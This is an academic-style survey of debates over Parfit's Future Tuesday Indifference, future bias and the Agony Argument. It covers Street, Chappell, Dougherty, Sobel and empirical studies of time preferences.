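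A comparison with belief supports Parfit's view more strongly. Suppose someone has eaten bread all his life and expects it to nourish him on every future day except next Tuesday. He has no explanation for the exception. His beliefs are consistent with one another and with everything he has seen, but he is being unreasonable. If an unsupported exception can be a fault in a consistent set of beliefs, it is fair to ask why it can't be a fault in a consistent set of desires.

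Humeans would usually answer that the exception about bread is almost certainly false, as the man will find out by Tuesday evening, whereas an indifference can't be false. Hume's own answer is different, because he denied that reason leads people to expect the future to be like the past. But the comparison is awkward for a modern Humean who thinks that consistency is enough to make a desire reasonable but not a belief.

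### Having no reason and ignoring one

The third step also combines the complaint that nothing supports the man's preference for Tuesday with the complaint that something counts against it. Rosemary Lowry and Martin Peterson's *Pure Time Preference* (2011) argues against Parfit that it isn't always irrational to prefer one time to another merely because of when it is. They suggest that a difference in time may be a "normatively neutral" ground for a preference even if it isn't a rational one.

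A neutral ground might be a favourite number. A traveller who always asks for seat 14 because she likes the number isn't making a mistake, even though the number doesn't make the seat better. Suppose that both of the Tuesday man's operations would cause 2 units of pain. Preferring the one on Tuesday seems equally harmless. By Parfit's wording, even this preference seems irrational, because he says that it is irrational to discriminate arbitrarily between equally bad pains. This standard looks too strict, at least when the preference only breaks a tie.

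The case is different when Tuesday's operation causes 10 units of pain. The man then accepts 8 extra units because of the calendar, as if the traveller had given up a comfortable seat for a broken one because it was numbered 14. If the extra pain counts against Tuesday's operation whatever he cares about, a neutral ground can't make up for it. But if it counts only when he cares about it, nothing counts against Tuesday and he doesn't need a ground for his preference. Most of the argument's force therefore comes from the 8 extra units, and the argument would be much weaker if he used his preference only to break ties.

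### Street's two versions

Sharon Street defended the Tuesday man in a 2009 paper, *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*, by imagining him in much more detail than Parfit did. Chappell (2009), in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*, describes the two versions of him that Street distinguishes.

In the first version, the man's preferences change at midnight, as they do in the table above. Street points out that his earlier and later selves then work against each other. On Monday he arranges to suffer on Tuesday to avoid a lesser pain on Wednesday, and on Tuesday he tries to undo the arrangement. Chappell says it is almost as if a new agent took over the man's body every Tuesday. This conflict complicates the example, because the earlier self may be doing something morally objectionable by imposing agony on a later self who will protest. People who recoil from the man's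 choice may be reacting to a kind of cruelty.

Chappell sets this version aside because of such complications, but it is the closest to Parfit's, in which the man cares in the normal way on Tuesdays. It also gives some desire-based theorists a way to criticise the man. If a person's reasons depend on his future desires as well as his present ones, the man has a strong reason on Monday to avoid an operation that he will desperately want to stop on Tuesday. These theorists would still have to explain why a future desire should count for someone who doesn't care about it now. Hume couldn't criticise the man in this way, because the man's lack of concern for his future desires involves no false judgment.

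In Street's second version, the attitude of the man, whom Chappell calls Indy, to Tuesday pain never changes. Perhaps because of some bizarre evolutionary history, he becomes detached from pain every Tuesday. He still has the sensations, but they don't trouble him, much as a Buddhist monk might remain calm while standing on hot coals. On Monday he is content to book the painful operation for Tuesday, during it he is calm, and on Wednesday he has no regrets. Street argues that once people picture such a man vividly, he no longer seems so obviously irrational.

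She seems to be right about Indy. If the operation won't make him suffer on Tuesday, he would be silly to have it on Wednesday. But then it is doubtful that he is indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays, because he doesn't suffer on Tuesdays.

### Chappell's reply

Chappell turns this doubt into an objection. Indy's detachment doesn't depend on what day he thinks it is. If he were locked in a dungeon with no way to track time, he might notice one morning that he no longer minded being in pain, and infer that it must be Tuesday. His preference for Tuesday could therefore be a response to how pain feels to him on that day. People with ordinary concerns also try to schedule painful things for when they will suffer least.

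To test indifference to Tuesdays as such, Chappell says, the suffering has to be exactly the same on both days. He therefore imagines someone whose psychology doesn't go through cycles and whose preferences refer to Tuesday under that description. If this person wrongly believes that it isn't Tuesday, pain is as agonising for him as ever. Chappell then offers the agent a choice:

- On Tuesday, a machine gives him the complete experience of intense suffering. If necessary, it makes him believe that it is Wednesday, or does whatever else it takes to stop him from detaching himself from the pain.
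- On Wednesday, the machine gives him moderate suffering.

With the same numbers as before, we can separate the strength of a painful sensation from how much the person suffers from it. Tuesday's operation always causes a sensation of strength 10, and Wednesday's a sensation of strength 2.

| Agent | Suffering on Tuesday | Suffering on Wednesday | Day he would choose in order to suffer less |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
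| The man who changes at midnight | 10 | 2 | Wednesday |
| Indy | 0 | 2 | Tuesday |
| Indy when the machine blocks his detachment | 10 | 2 | Wednesday |

If Indy chooses Wednesday when the machine can block his detachment, he was never indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays, but had an unusual ability to avoid it. If he chooses Tuesday, he accepts 8 more units of real suffering because of the day, and the explanation that made him seem reasonable no longer applies. Chappell concludes that, either way, genuine indifference to future Tuesdays seems as irrational as ever.

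This is a good reply to the claim that a vivid picture of Indy makes Tuesday indifference look sane, but it doesn't prove that someone who chooses Tuesday is making a mistake. Street could accept that he looks irrational and say that the appearance is misleading. She could also point out that the reply depends on the victim being deceived. Suffering seems to consist partly in minding what one feels, so it is hard to picture a man who knows it is Tuesday, is indifferent to Tuesday pain even while feeling it, and still suffers in the ordinary way.

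But the deception also creates a problem for desire-based theorists, particularly those who appeal to informed desires. The man strapped to the machine on Tuesday believes it is Wednesday and is begging for the pain to stop. If he would stop caring about the pain on learning the date, then his desire for relief depends on a false belief. The theory seems to imply that, although he is in agony, he has no informed desire for the pain to stop.

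One way out is to say that he has two desires: an immediate wish for this sensation to end, which depends only on how it feels, and his settled view about pain on Tuesdays. The man on the machine knows exactly what this pain is like, just as Sobel's ice-cream taster knows the flavour in her mouth. A theorist who gives priority to the immediate wish can say that the man has a reason to want relief. But if that wish also gives him a reason on Monday to avoid Tuesday's operation, his Tuesday indifference no longer determines what he has reason to do, and the theorist is again counting a desire that the man doesn't yet have.

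### Caligula and other coherent eccentrics

Street also defends a more general claim that would survive even if Chappell were right about Indy. The Tuesday man is what she calls an ideally coherent eccentric, an imaginary person with bizarre ends but no false beliefs or inconsistent attitudes. Another is Allan Gibbard's version of the Roman emperor Caligula, who wants to torture people for fun and would still want to after any amount of clear thinking. Critics use such characters against every theory that bases reasons on a person's own attitudes, because these theories seem to imply that Caligula has a reason to torture people.

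Street accepts that implication. On her view, Humean constructivism, a person's reasons for action depend on what follows from the values they already hold, and different people may start from entirely different values. If someone can be fully coherent and still not care about agony on Tuesdays, or about other people's suffering, nothing else could give them a reason to care.

Korsgaard also thinks that reasons depend on a person's own standpoint, but she believes that anyone who values anything is committed to valuing humanity. If so, a coherent Caligula would be impossible. Korsgaard would need a very powerful argument to show this, because Caligula values torturing people, and it isn't clear what he would be contradicting if he placed no value on the people he tortures. Street's view of what coherence can establish is more plausible, though partly because she claims so little for it.

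Street's conclusion is less permissive than it sounds. If Caligula has a reason to torture people, it doesn't follow that anyone else has a reason to let him. His victims have good reason to escape, and the rest of Rome can lock him up and call him a monster without first showing that he has reasoned badly. Hubin takes a similar view of people with Nazi values. But Street can't say that Caligula is missing something he would recognise if he reasoned better, and many people want to say that about him.

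The arbitrariness argument doesn't help critics who think that Caligula's end is irrational. Caligula would be happy to torture anybody, so he draws no arbitrary line between victims. Suppose he had a brother who wanted to torture people only on Tuesdays and cared about them in the ordinary way for the rest of the week. The brother's pattern of concern would be more open to rational criticism by Parfit's test, since he treats the same suffering differently depending on the day, even though he would be less dangerous than Caligula. The critics therefore have to object to what Caligula wants on grounds other than arbitrariness.

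### Explaining the reaction

Most people who hear about the Tuesday man feel that something is badly wrong with him. Parfit treats this reaction as evidence that the man is ignoring a reason. A Humean has to explain the reaction some other way.

Parfit's own examples suggest that people don't simply mistake the man's strangeness for irrationality, though that would be the simplest explanation of their reaction. He quotes Thomas Nagel, who imagined someone wanting there to be parsley on the moon and trying to smuggle some onto the next rocket. Parfit calls this "an excellent whim". He also discusses a claim that certain Japanese couples leap from precipices at the height of their ecstasy because they want their lives to end at the best point. He finds their desire unusual but not clearly irrational, since they can plausibly see the fading of their ecstasy as worth avoiding. In both cases it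 is possible to see something appealing in what the person wants, but it is much harder to see anything appealing about agony on a Tuesday.

A second explanation is that readers don't imagine the case as described. They may picture the man on Tuesday afternoon, cursing himself for the booking, and so respond to a conflict between his earlier and later selves. Or they may doubt that anyone could fully grasp how much the operation will hurt and still not care, and so tacitly attribute to him a false belief or a failure of imagination. Street's method tests for this. It weakens the reaction in Indy's case, but Chappell's version contains no change of attitude at midnight, and the choice of more suffering still looks crazy to Chappell. So hidden inconsistency probably explains some of the reaction but not all.

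On the best Humean explanation, people mistake a calm passion, their own dislike of pain, for reason. When they imagine the man's operation, they imagine it happening to them, and his choice appals them. If evolution had produced creatures who didn't care about pain that fell on one particular day of the week, they might find it bizarre that humans care about pain on every day.

We can test this by keeping the arbitrary line and taking away the pain. Imagine a birdwatcher who loves seeing rare birds but has no interest in seeing them on a Tuesday. She has no false beliefs about birds or the calendar. Most people would probably find her merely eccentric. Her line is just as arbitrary as the Tuesday man's, so if arbitrariness were the main problem, she should seem about as irrational as he does.

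Humeans can say they would expect this result if the reaction came from a shared dislike of pain, because few people care very much about missing a rare bird. Value-based theorists would expect it too, because they think agony matters a great deal and one more sighting matters much less, so the birdwatcher loses very little by making an arbitrary exception. The test therefore doesn't favor either theory. But it suggests that a critic can't condemn the Tuesday man just by showing that his line is arbitrary. The critic must also defend the claim that the man's pain gives him a reason to avoid it on a day when he doesn't care about it.

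## Ordinary preferences about when pain and pleasure happen

As far as anyone knows, no real person is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. But most people care when their pains and pleasures happen, and the timing often matters to them for its own sake. If it is irrational to care less about one of two equal pains just because of when it happens, nearly everyone may be irrational in the same way as the Tuesday man.

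### Near bias and future bias

People have a near bias if, other things being equal, they want good experiences to come sooner and bad ones to come later. Someone with a strong near bias might choose an hour of pain next month over half an hour today. People have a future bias if they would rather have their pleasures ahead of them and their pains behind them. A man who gets home from a good holiday and wishes it were still to come has a future bias.

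Other things have to be equal because people have many ordinary reasons to care about timing, while the disputed preferences respond to the time itself. In a survey of the debate, *Rationality and Time Bias*, Podgorski (2025) gives the example of a voucher for dinner in a year's time. It is worth less than dinner tonight partly because the restaurant may close or the diner's tastes may change, and nobody disputes that this is a good reason to prefer tonight. He also sets aside the wish for a life that gets better as it goes on, because it concerns the shape of the whole life.

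It is hard to tell how many people have this pure near bias. In the Stanford marshmallow experiment, children could eat one marshmallow right away or wait fifteen minutes and get two. The children who didn't wait are a popular example of near bias. But Phillips (2021), in *Why Future-Bias Isn't Rationally Evaluable*, notes that many of them came from poor homes and seem to have doubted that the extra marshmallow would ever arrive. If so, they had a good reason to eat the first one.

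Most philosophers think that pure near bias is irrational. Parfit (1984), in a paper on rationality and time, quotes Hume's remark that when he thinks about an action a year away, he always resolves to prefer the greater good. Hume adds that his resolve weakens as the time approaches. C. I. Lewis thought that caring less about the more distant future was so clearly irrational that the view wasn't worth discussing. According to Phillips, economists and psychologists are more tolerant because they are more likely to think that only inconsistent preferences can be irrational.

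Future bias has a much better reputation, largely because of another of Parfit's examples.

### The patient who can't remember

A patient wakes up in hospital. She is there for an operation that is safe but extremely painful, and she can't have an anaesthetic because she has to cooperate with the surgeon. Afterwards the staff give patients a drug that removes their memories of the last few hours, so she doesn't know whether she has had her operation. The nurse knows the facts about two patients but can't remember which of them this patient is. Either she had a ten-hour operation yesterday, the longest ever performed, or she will have a one-hour operation later today.

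Parfit imagines himself as the patient and says that he would be greatly relieved to learn that he had suffered for ten hours yesterday rather than having one hour of pain still to come today. He therefore prefers a life that contains nine more hours of agony. Nothing about the pain itself seems to support this preference, since an hour of it was just as bad yesterday as it would be today.

Like the patient, the Tuesday man prefers more pain to less because of when it falls. People think he is crazy, but hardly anyone thinks this about the patient. Dougherty (2015) writes in *Future-Bias and Practical Reason* that some people even think something would be wrong with a patient who didn't mind which operation was hers.

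Parfit said he was completely indifferent to his own past suffering. Meghan Sullivan, who thinks future bias is irrational, believes most people give no weight to past pains and pleasures. Dougherty finds this attitude odd, because a person who had it wouldn't care whether their childhood had been full of adventure and friendship or full of bullying.

Parfit also thought people don't have this bias about others. He imagines living in exile and hearing that his dying mother faces months of terrible pain. The next day he learns that she has already suffered those months of pain and died. He says this wouldn't relieve his distress. Critics such as David Brink have used this asymmetry against future bias. If people have the bias only about their own pains and pleasures, it looks more like a quirk of emotion than a response to a reason.

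### The astronaut's dinner

Until recently, philosophers mostly relied on their own reactions to such cases. Preston Greene, Andrew Latham, Kristie Miller and James Norton have put similar questions to hundreds of people. In *Hedonic and Non-Hedonic Bias Toward the Future* (2021), some participants imagined being an astronaut halfway through a ten-year voyage. The ship's food is bland, but on one day the dispenser serves either the astronaut's favourite meal or the one they most dislike. The astronaut wakes from a dream about it and can't remember whether it has come yet. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that they would prefer to learn that the meal came yesterday, or that it is coming tomorrow.

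The experiment had 813 participants, and scores above 4 indicated future bias. The average was 5.76 when people answered about their own meals and 4.87 when they answered about an astronaut's meals, and most people showed the bias in both cases. Other participants considered events that the astronaut wouldn't experience, such as someone on Earth releasing embarrassing photographs. Their averages were much closer to neutral.

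The result for Freddie was unexpected because of an earlier study by Eugene Caruso, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson. In that study, people thought they should get 60% more pay for dull data entry they had yet to do than for the same work already done, but they set the same pay for a stranger whether the work was past or future. Greene and his co-authors suggest that people put themselves in Freddie's place, which is harder to do with a stranger they know nothing about. Whatever the explanation, critics can no longer assume that people are future-biased only about themselves.

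A preference between equal meals might be only a tiebreaker, like the traveller's fondness for seat 14. Greene, Latham and colleagues (2021) therefore made the options unequal in *On Preferring that Overall, Things are Worse*, asking 302 participants to compare one meal tomorrow with ten that the astronaut had already eaten.

| Meals | Future-biased answer | Share who agreed | Share who disagreed | Neither |
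| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Own disliked meals | Ten in the past rather than one tomorrow | 62.5% | 18.2% | 19.3% |
| Freddie's disliked meals | Ten in the past rather than one tomorrow | 77.1% | 12.9% | 10.0% |
| Own favourite meals | One tomorrow rather than ten in the past | 12.9% | 65.7% | 21.4% |
| Freddie's favourite meals | One tomorrow rather than ten in the past | 16.2% | 64.9% | 18.9% |

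Most people preferred ten bad meals in the past to one in the future, as Parfit would have predicted. But most people also preferred ten good meals in the past to one in the future, so Sullivan seems to be wrong that past pleasures count for nothing. *How Much Do We Discount Past Pleasures?*, by Greene, Latham and colleagues, examines this more closely. People did prefer the future pleasure when the past one was only twice as great, according to *Memory, Anticipation, and Future Bias*.

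Brink suggests that people want pain to be over because waiting for it is unpleasant, which would be an ordinary reason and not a pure time bias. Dread could easily explain a preference between equal meals, but dreading one dinner for a day is hardly worse than eating nine more. The dinners were hypothetical, so the percentages are only rough evidence of people's preferences about ten hours of surgery.

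### Can anything about time justify the bias?

The patient's preference wouldn't be arbitrary if the difference between past and future gave her a reason for it. Arthur Prior thought that the relief people express by saying "Thank goodness that's over" shows something about time. On one view, time passes in the sense that there is an objective fact about which moment is present, and this fact keeps changing, so a future pain approaches and a past pain recedes. On the rival view, events are spread out in time much as towns are in space, and no moment is objectively present.

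*Belief in Robust Temporal Passage (Probably) Does Not Explain Future-Bias* tests whether people are future-biased because they believe that time passes. Participants again imagined being the astronaut, this time a physicist who had discovered either that time passes or that it doesn't. The researchers excluded 433 of the 694 participants, mostly for failing to answer every question or getting a check question wrong. Of the remaining 261, about 80% were future-biased when the astronaut had discovered that time passes, and about 64% when the astronaut had discovered that it doesn't.

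The researchers also asked people how likely it was that our universe is like the one in the story, and the answers made no detectable difference to their preferences. Perhaps people went along with the story so fully that their own beliefs didn't matter. But even then, most people had a future bias while imagining that time doesn't pass, so the belief that time passes can't fully explain the bias.

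It is also unclear why the passage of time would justify future bias. *What Time-travel Teaches Us About Future-Bias* uses time-travel stories to argue that the structure of time can't justify it. Suppose a woman is about to step into a machine that will take her back 300 years for a painful operation. The operation is in the past, but she will surely dread it. A defender of future bias can reply that what matters is that the operation is still ahead of her in her own life. But then the justification no longer comes from the structure of time.

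Another possible justification is that nobody can do anything about the past. In a survey of 1,462 people, *Future bias in action* found significantly less future bias when participants imagined being able to affect their own past experiences. Our inability to affect the past is therefore probably part of the explanation, although some bias remained. Parfit, as Phillips retells it, objects to treating this inability as a justification. Someone who is certain to be tortured this afternoon can't do anything about that either, yet they would care about it far more than if it were already over.

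### Dougherty's two pills

Dougherty (2011), in *On Whether to Prefer Pain to Pass*, argues that future bias can lead people to make themselves worse off, even though they can't choose what has already happened to them. His argument assumes that they are also risk averse, meaning that they are willing to give up at least a little expected value to narrow the gap between the better and worse outcomes of a gamble. People who buy fire insurance do this, since they know that the insurer expects to make a profit.

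A patient enters hospital on Monday with an even chance of each of two courses of surgery. The early course involves four painful hours on Tuesday and one on Thursday, while the late course involves three painful hours on Thursday. She forgets each operation for several days afterwards, but she can always see a calendar.

The hospital offers her one pill on Monday and another on Wednesday, and each works only if she takes it that day. Monday's pill shortens Thursday's pain by 29 minutes if she is on the early course and lengthens it by 31 minutes if she is on the late one. Wednesday's pill lengthens Thursday's pain by 30 minutes on the early course and shortens it by 30 minutes on the late one. The table shows how many minutes of pain she has ahead of her.

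| When, and which pills she takes | Early course | Late course | Average | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monday, no pill | 300 | 180 | 240 | 120 |
| Monday, first pill | 271 | 211 | 241 | 60 |
| Wednesday, first pill only | 31 | 211 | 121 | 180 |
| Wednesday, both pills | 61 | 181 | 121 | 120 |

On Monday, the first pill halves the gap and adds one minute to the average. Dougherty supposes that she is willing to accept the extra minute, and if she weren't, he could make the increase smaller. By Wednesday, any surgery on Tuesday is over, so she now hopes that she is on the early course. The second pill narrows the gap again without changing the average, so she takes it too.

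Without the pills, she would have had 60 minutes of pain on Thursday with the early course or 180 with the late one. Now she will have 61 or 181, so she has given herself an extra minute of pain and gained nothing. The table gives past pain no weight, but she would make the same choices if she gave it a small weight.

Knowing about both pills in advance doesn't help her. On Monday she prefers to take the first pill whether or not she will take the second, and on Wednesday she prefers to take the second whether or not she took the first. Dougherty compares the patient on Monday and the patient on Wednesday to the two people in a prisoner's dilemma, who each do what they judge best and both end up worse off than if neither had. She could avoid the loss if she could bind herself on Monday to refuse both pills.

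The Tuesday man similarly paid to move his operation and then paid to move it back. A Humean might say that in both cases preferences changed, and that this isn't irrational, as when a woman who was liberal in her youth becomes conservative in middle age. Dougherty replies that the woman no longer endorses her earlier politics, while the patient endorses both of her conflicting preferences, each for its own time. He thinks this makes it plausible that reason requires the patient's preferences to fit together over time.

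Dougherty doesn't claim to have proved that future bias is irrational. He thinks one could instead give up risk aversion, say that only the combination of the two is irrational, or deny that preferences that lead to such a loss are irrational. A Humean could even accept on these grounds that future bias is irrational, because the argument relies on the patient's preferences working against each other and doesn't assume that past pain matters as much as future pain.

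### Blaming the combination

*Can We Turn People Into Pain Pumps?* offered imaginary versions of the two pills to 75 philosophy students. Thirty-seven students took the first pill, 34 took the second, and 19 (25.3%) took both. Students who took one pill were not detectably more or less likely to take the other. The paper counts anyone who refused the second pill as not future-biased, which seems wrong, since a future-biased student who doesn't mind risk has no reason to take it. So the experiment is better evidence of how many people would fall into Dougherty's trap than of how many are future-biased.

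The same paper argues that if anything is irrational here, it is the combination of future bias and risk aversion. Circular preferences, like those Maurice seemed to have about his holidays, are also harmless individually. Dougherty worries that we can see what is wrong with a circle, but not easily why two acceptable attitudes to pain and risk should conflict. I would still blame the combination, because the table seems to explain the conflict. The early course is the worse outcome on Monday and the better one on Wednesday, so insurance against one outcome undoes insurance against the other.

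Dougherty's 2015 paper gives an argument that doesn't assume risk aversion. In it, Victoria counts five hours of past pain as no worse than one hour of future pain. On Saturday she decides that five unpleasant hours of clearing rubbish from a riverbank would be her fair share. On Sunday she works for five hours and then reflects that these hours, now past, count as only one, so it seems she should stay for another four.

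That would be absurd, but the absurdity comes from Dougherty's stipulation that Victoria measures her contribution by how much she minds the hours at the moment of judging. Most people with a future bias would count the hours and be glad that the work was over.

### Whether future bias is open to assessment

Phillips defends people with a future bias differently, by arguing that the bias is neither rational nor irrational. She thinks a preference can be rational or irrational only if the person could, in principle, form it by reflecting on the alternatives. To form a preference about their own pain this way, they would have to imagine each alternative from the inside, and what they imagined would have to include whatever makes them prefer one to the other. She concludes that no future-biased preference meets these conditions.

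We run into a difficulty when we try to do this for the hospital case. When we imagine the ten-hour operation from the inside, we imagine pain that is happening now. But the patient prefers that operation because it is over, and its being over isn't part of what it was like.

If this is the problem, it doesn't protect the Tuesday man from criticism, because he can easily imagine lying on the operating table in agony and knowing that it is Tuesday. Phillips's view would explain why we may criticise him but not the patient. But Phillips's conditions are demanding. The patient understands that one operation would be over and the other wouldn't, and it isn't obvious why she must also be able to feel the difference in imagination before anyone can ask whether her preference makes sense.

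### Weakening connections

Parfit defended caring less about the distant future. He thought people have special reason to care about their own future partly because of the psychological connections between their present and later selves, such as memories, intentions, beliefs and traits of character. These connections usually become fewer over longer periods, so it can be rational to care less about what happens a long time from now. A person who reasons like this discounts for lost connections and not for the passing of time as such, so the discounting isn't arbitrary.

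Ahmed (2018), in *Rationality and Future Discounting*, objects that this kind of discounting makes people exploitable, because connections fade at different speeds. A memory of breakfast may be gone in a week, while a character trait may last for decades. Suppose half of Alice's connections never fade and the other half fade at a rate of 50% a year. After one year she has 75% of them, and after two years 62.5%. If she cares about her future in proportion, delaying a pleasure from now until next year reduces its value to her by a quarter, but delaying it from next year until the year after reduces it by only a sixth. When next year comes, she will discount from that new present, so the second delay will also reduce the pleasure's value by a quarter, and she will be less patient than she now plans to be.

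Ahmed shows what can go wrong with a deliberately extreme example. Alice expects 60 units of well-being on Wednesday and 60 on Thursday.

1. On Monday she counts a unit on Thursday as worth 0.8 of a unit on Wednesday, so she gives up 20 units on Wednesday for 30 more on Thursday. She now expects 40 and 90.
2. On Tuesday she counts a unit on Thursday as worth only 0.2 of a unit on Wednesday, so she gives up 40 units on Thursday for 10 more on Wednesday. She ends up with 50 on each day.

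She is worse off on both days. Someone who discounted by the same proportion for every day of delay would avoid this, so the objection doesn't apply to near bias in general. But it applies to Parfit's defence of near bias if connections fade at different speeds, which seems likely.

Parfit's defence wouldn't justify the hospital patient's preference, because she has roughly as much in common with herself yesterday as with herself this afternoon. It wouldn't justify the Tuesday man's preference either, since he is just as connected to himself next Tuesday as to himself next Wednesday.

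### Back to the Tuesday man

Suppose first that the patient's preference is acceptable. Then Parfit's objection to the Tuesday man needs revising. Parfit complained that the man cares less about a pain because of a "purely positional" property, but being in the past is purely positional too. A critic who excuses the patient has to explain why that difference in timing may matter when the day of the week may not. "It's over" sounds like a better reason not to care about a pain than "It's on a Tuesday", but that is a judgment about what is worth caring about.

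Suppose instead that future bias is irrational. Then most people have an irrational final preference, since they want their pains to be over for its own sake and would accept more pain overall to have it behind them. Many people could share this mistake, as they do some mistakes about probability, and critics of future bias such as Sullivan accept that it is widespread. But a critic who thinks that nearly everyone is wrong about the patient needs some reason to trust their reaction that the Tuesday man is crazy.

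Podgorski's character Garfield makes the choice clearer. Garfield prefers pain on any other day to equal pain on a Monday, whether the Monday is past, present or future. He would have surgery without an anaesthetic on a Tuesday rather than with one on a Monday, and he is relieved to learn that a childhood accident he had forgotten happened on a Tuesday. Since his preferences don't change as time passes, no one can exploit him with Dougherty's pills. The main remaining objection is that he cares about an arbitrary difference.

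On Podgorski's reading, a difference is arbitrary if it gives no reason to prefer one thing to another. So anyone who calls Garfield's preference arbitrary is saying that he has no reason for it, and a Humean can answer that final preferences don't need reasons. Sullivan treats the ban on arbitrary preferences as a basic requirement of consistency. Podgorski disagrees, and he seems to be right, because preferring apples to oranges for no reason doesn't conflict with anything.

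Podgorski finds serious weaknesses in most of the arguments on both sides. He suggests that the case against every kind of time bias may depend on the case against preferences like Garfield's. If so, a critic who says that agony is worth avoiding even on a Tuesday must also decide whether past agony matters too.

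## Agony and whether some things are worth avoiding whatever one wants

The charge of arbitrariness left Parfit needing a further claim, that agony is worth avoiding no matter what a person cares about. He defends it in *On What Matters* (2011) and uses it to argue that all desire-based theories of reasons are false.

### The Agony Argument

According to Parfit's value-based theory, people have a reason to want to avoid agony because of how it feels, and so they have a reason to do whatever would prevent it. The desire-based theories he attacks derive a person's reasons only from the desires that person has now, or would have now after informed deliberation.

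Suppose that Vera will have an hour of agony next month unless she takes a pill tonight. The pill is free and has no side effects. She knows all this and has imagined the hour accurately, but she doesn't care about it, and nothing that she does care about depends on it. When the hour comes, she will be desperate for it to end. Parfit's argument, as Sobel sets it out, has two premises:

1. People have a reason now to avoid their own future agony.
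2. Desire-based theories can't account for this reason, because they imply that someone like Vera doesn't have it.

If both are true, desire-based theories leave out a reason that exists.

A desire-based theorist might object that nobody can be in agony without wanting it to stop. Parfit agrees, but Vera isn't in agony tonight, and she can know that next month she will want the agony to stop without wanting that now.

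The theorist might say instead that Vera would want to avoid the agony if she were fully rational. Parfit replies that "fully rational" is ambiguous. People are procedurally rational if they deliberate well, for instance by imagining the effects of each choice and avoiding wishful thinking. To be substantively rational, they must also want what they have decisive reasons to want. Vera has deliberated well, so anyone who still calls her less than fully rational is using the substantive standard, which only a value-based theorist is entitled to use.

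An older objection to desire-based theories was that they give people no reason to be moral if they don't care about morality. Many desire-based theorists accept this, as Street does about Caligula. Sobel thinks it is much harder to accept that Vera has no reason to take the pill. Street accepts that too, and so rejects the first premise. Sobel keeps the premise and argues that a desire-based theory can explain why it is true.

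### Disliking a sensation and wanting it to end

Parfit thinks the state of having a sensation one dislikes is bad, but painful sensations aren't bad in themselves. He thinks people have no reasons for liking some sensations and disliking others. If Vera had the same sensation next month but didn't dislike it, her state wouldn't be bad and she wouldn't be in agony.

Parfit distinguishes disliking a sensation from the desire that usually accompanies it, which is not to be in the state of having a sensation one dislikes. A drug could fulfil this desire by removing either the sensation or just the dislike, whereas it makes no sense to talk of fulfilling a dislike. People can also want to avoid a pain that is a month away, though they can dislike only what they are feeling now. Although nobody has a reason to dislike a sensation, Parfit thinks everyone has a reason to want not to be in agony.

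He needs the distinction because he admits that whether a sensation is bad for someone depends on how they react to it. If that reaction were a desire, he would be admitting that some reasons come from desires after all.

### Parfit's companion arguments

Parfit's All or Nothing Argument is meant to show that desires never give anyone reasons. Suppose someone wants to be in agony tomorrow for its own sake. Parfit thinks it absurd to say that this desire gives him any reason to bring the agony about. But a theorist who bases all reasons on desires can't dismiss a desire because of its object. Parfit concludes that if this desire gives no reason, no other desire does either. He adds that every chain of desire-based reasons begins with a desire that the person has no such reason to have, so desire-based theories are "built on sand".

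Street would presumably reject the first step and say that a coherent person who wanted agony would have a reason to pursue it. Sobel objects instead to Parfit's charge that subjective theories are built on sand. He points out that Parfit himself thinks people have no reasons for their likes and dislikes, but that these still give them reasons to act. So Parfit can't object to a theory just because it bases reasons on attitudes that people have no reason to hold.

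In the Incoherence Argument, Parfit asks why a desire-based theorist should care whether desires are informed. He thinks that learning more about an option is useful because its features might give us reasons to want it, but desire-based theorists deny that features give us such reasons. Enoch made much the same objection with his watch example, and Sobel answers both that information lets people want the thing itself rather than a false picture of it.

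### Whether disliking is a kind of desire

Sobel doubts Parfit has shown that likes and dislikes aren't desires. Parfit contrasts disliking a sensation with one particular desire, the desire not to be having a sensation one dislikes. But even if disliking isn't that desire, it could be a different one, aimed at the sensation itself.

The particular contrasts don't settle the matter either, because some desires may also be limited to what a person is experiencing now, and not every desire can be satisfied in two ways. Someone who wants to smell a flower, for example, can't get what she wants by losing interest in it.

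Sobel's positive argument is that if dislikes give people reasons, stronger dislikes presumably give stronger reasons, so there must be some way to compare dislikes. The natural way is to ask which of two sensations the person would rather not have, going only by how they feel. The answer is a preference, and desire-based theories are about preferences. Roger Crisp offers a counterexample in which someone who has never felt serious pain wants to feel it briefly, for the novelty, without enjoying it at all. Sobel answers that this person wants the pain because it is new to him, not because of how it feels.

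An earlier paper, Sobel's *Pain for Objectivists* (2005), presents the problem as a dilemma between two views of pleasure and pain. On the first, they are distinctive feelings, like pins and needles, with no necessary connection to what anyone wants. But then someone could have the feeling we call pleasure and be indifferent to it, and it would be odd to insist that she had a reason to seek it. On the second, a feeling counts as pleasure partly because the person having it wants it for how it feels. But then her wanting it seems to explain why she has a reason to seek it.

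Parfit avoids the first option by making dislike part of agony, which brings him close to the second. Vera's hour will be bad because of this dislike, which she has no reason to have, and it hardly matters whether we call it a desire. Sobel concludes that the Agony Argument can't refute the view that all our reasons come from our happening to favour some things and disfavour others.

That seems right about the hour itself, but it doesn't help Vera tonight, because the dislike won't exist until next month.

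### Counting desires that one will have later

Sobel therefore proposes the Reasons Transfer Principle: if a person will later have a reason to get something, she has a reason now to make it easier to get. Next month Vera will want to be free of her agony, and that desire will give her a reason to be free of it. So she has a reason tonight to take the pill, even though she doesn't care now.

The principle includes no claim about which things are worth wanting. If Vera were going to stay calm, it would give her no reason to take the pill. If she were going to develop a passion for opera, it would give her a reason to start saving for tickets. Sobel thinks the principle is no more suspicious than the rule about taking the means to one's ends. Both apply to people whether or not they care about them, and both serve whatever concerns a person has.

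Parfit suggested in conversation that desire-based theorists may specify what goes into deliberation, such as accurate information, but not what must come out of it. Sobel points out that transitivity also restricts what may come out, and everyone allows desire-based theorists to require it.

Shemmer (2019), in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, also defends a desire-based theory but thinks Sobel's argument for the principle is circular. Sobel says that following the principle serves the agent's concerns. But tonight it serves only concerns that Vera will have next month, and whether those count tonight is what the argument was meant to settle.

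Sobel answers that Vera is one person who exists through time, so next month's concerns are hers as much as tonight's are. Thomas Nagel worries that anyone who moves from a person's present concerns to the concerns of her whole life has no good ground for stopping there, and should go on to count everybody's. Sobel gives the same answer to this worry, since other people's concerns aren't Vera's. Shemmer objects that a birthday ten years from now will also be hers, but it doesn't follow that she should celebrate it today. This is a good objection, because Sobel's answer explains why Vera's future concerns matter more to her reasons than a stranger's concerns do, but not why they should matter before she has them.

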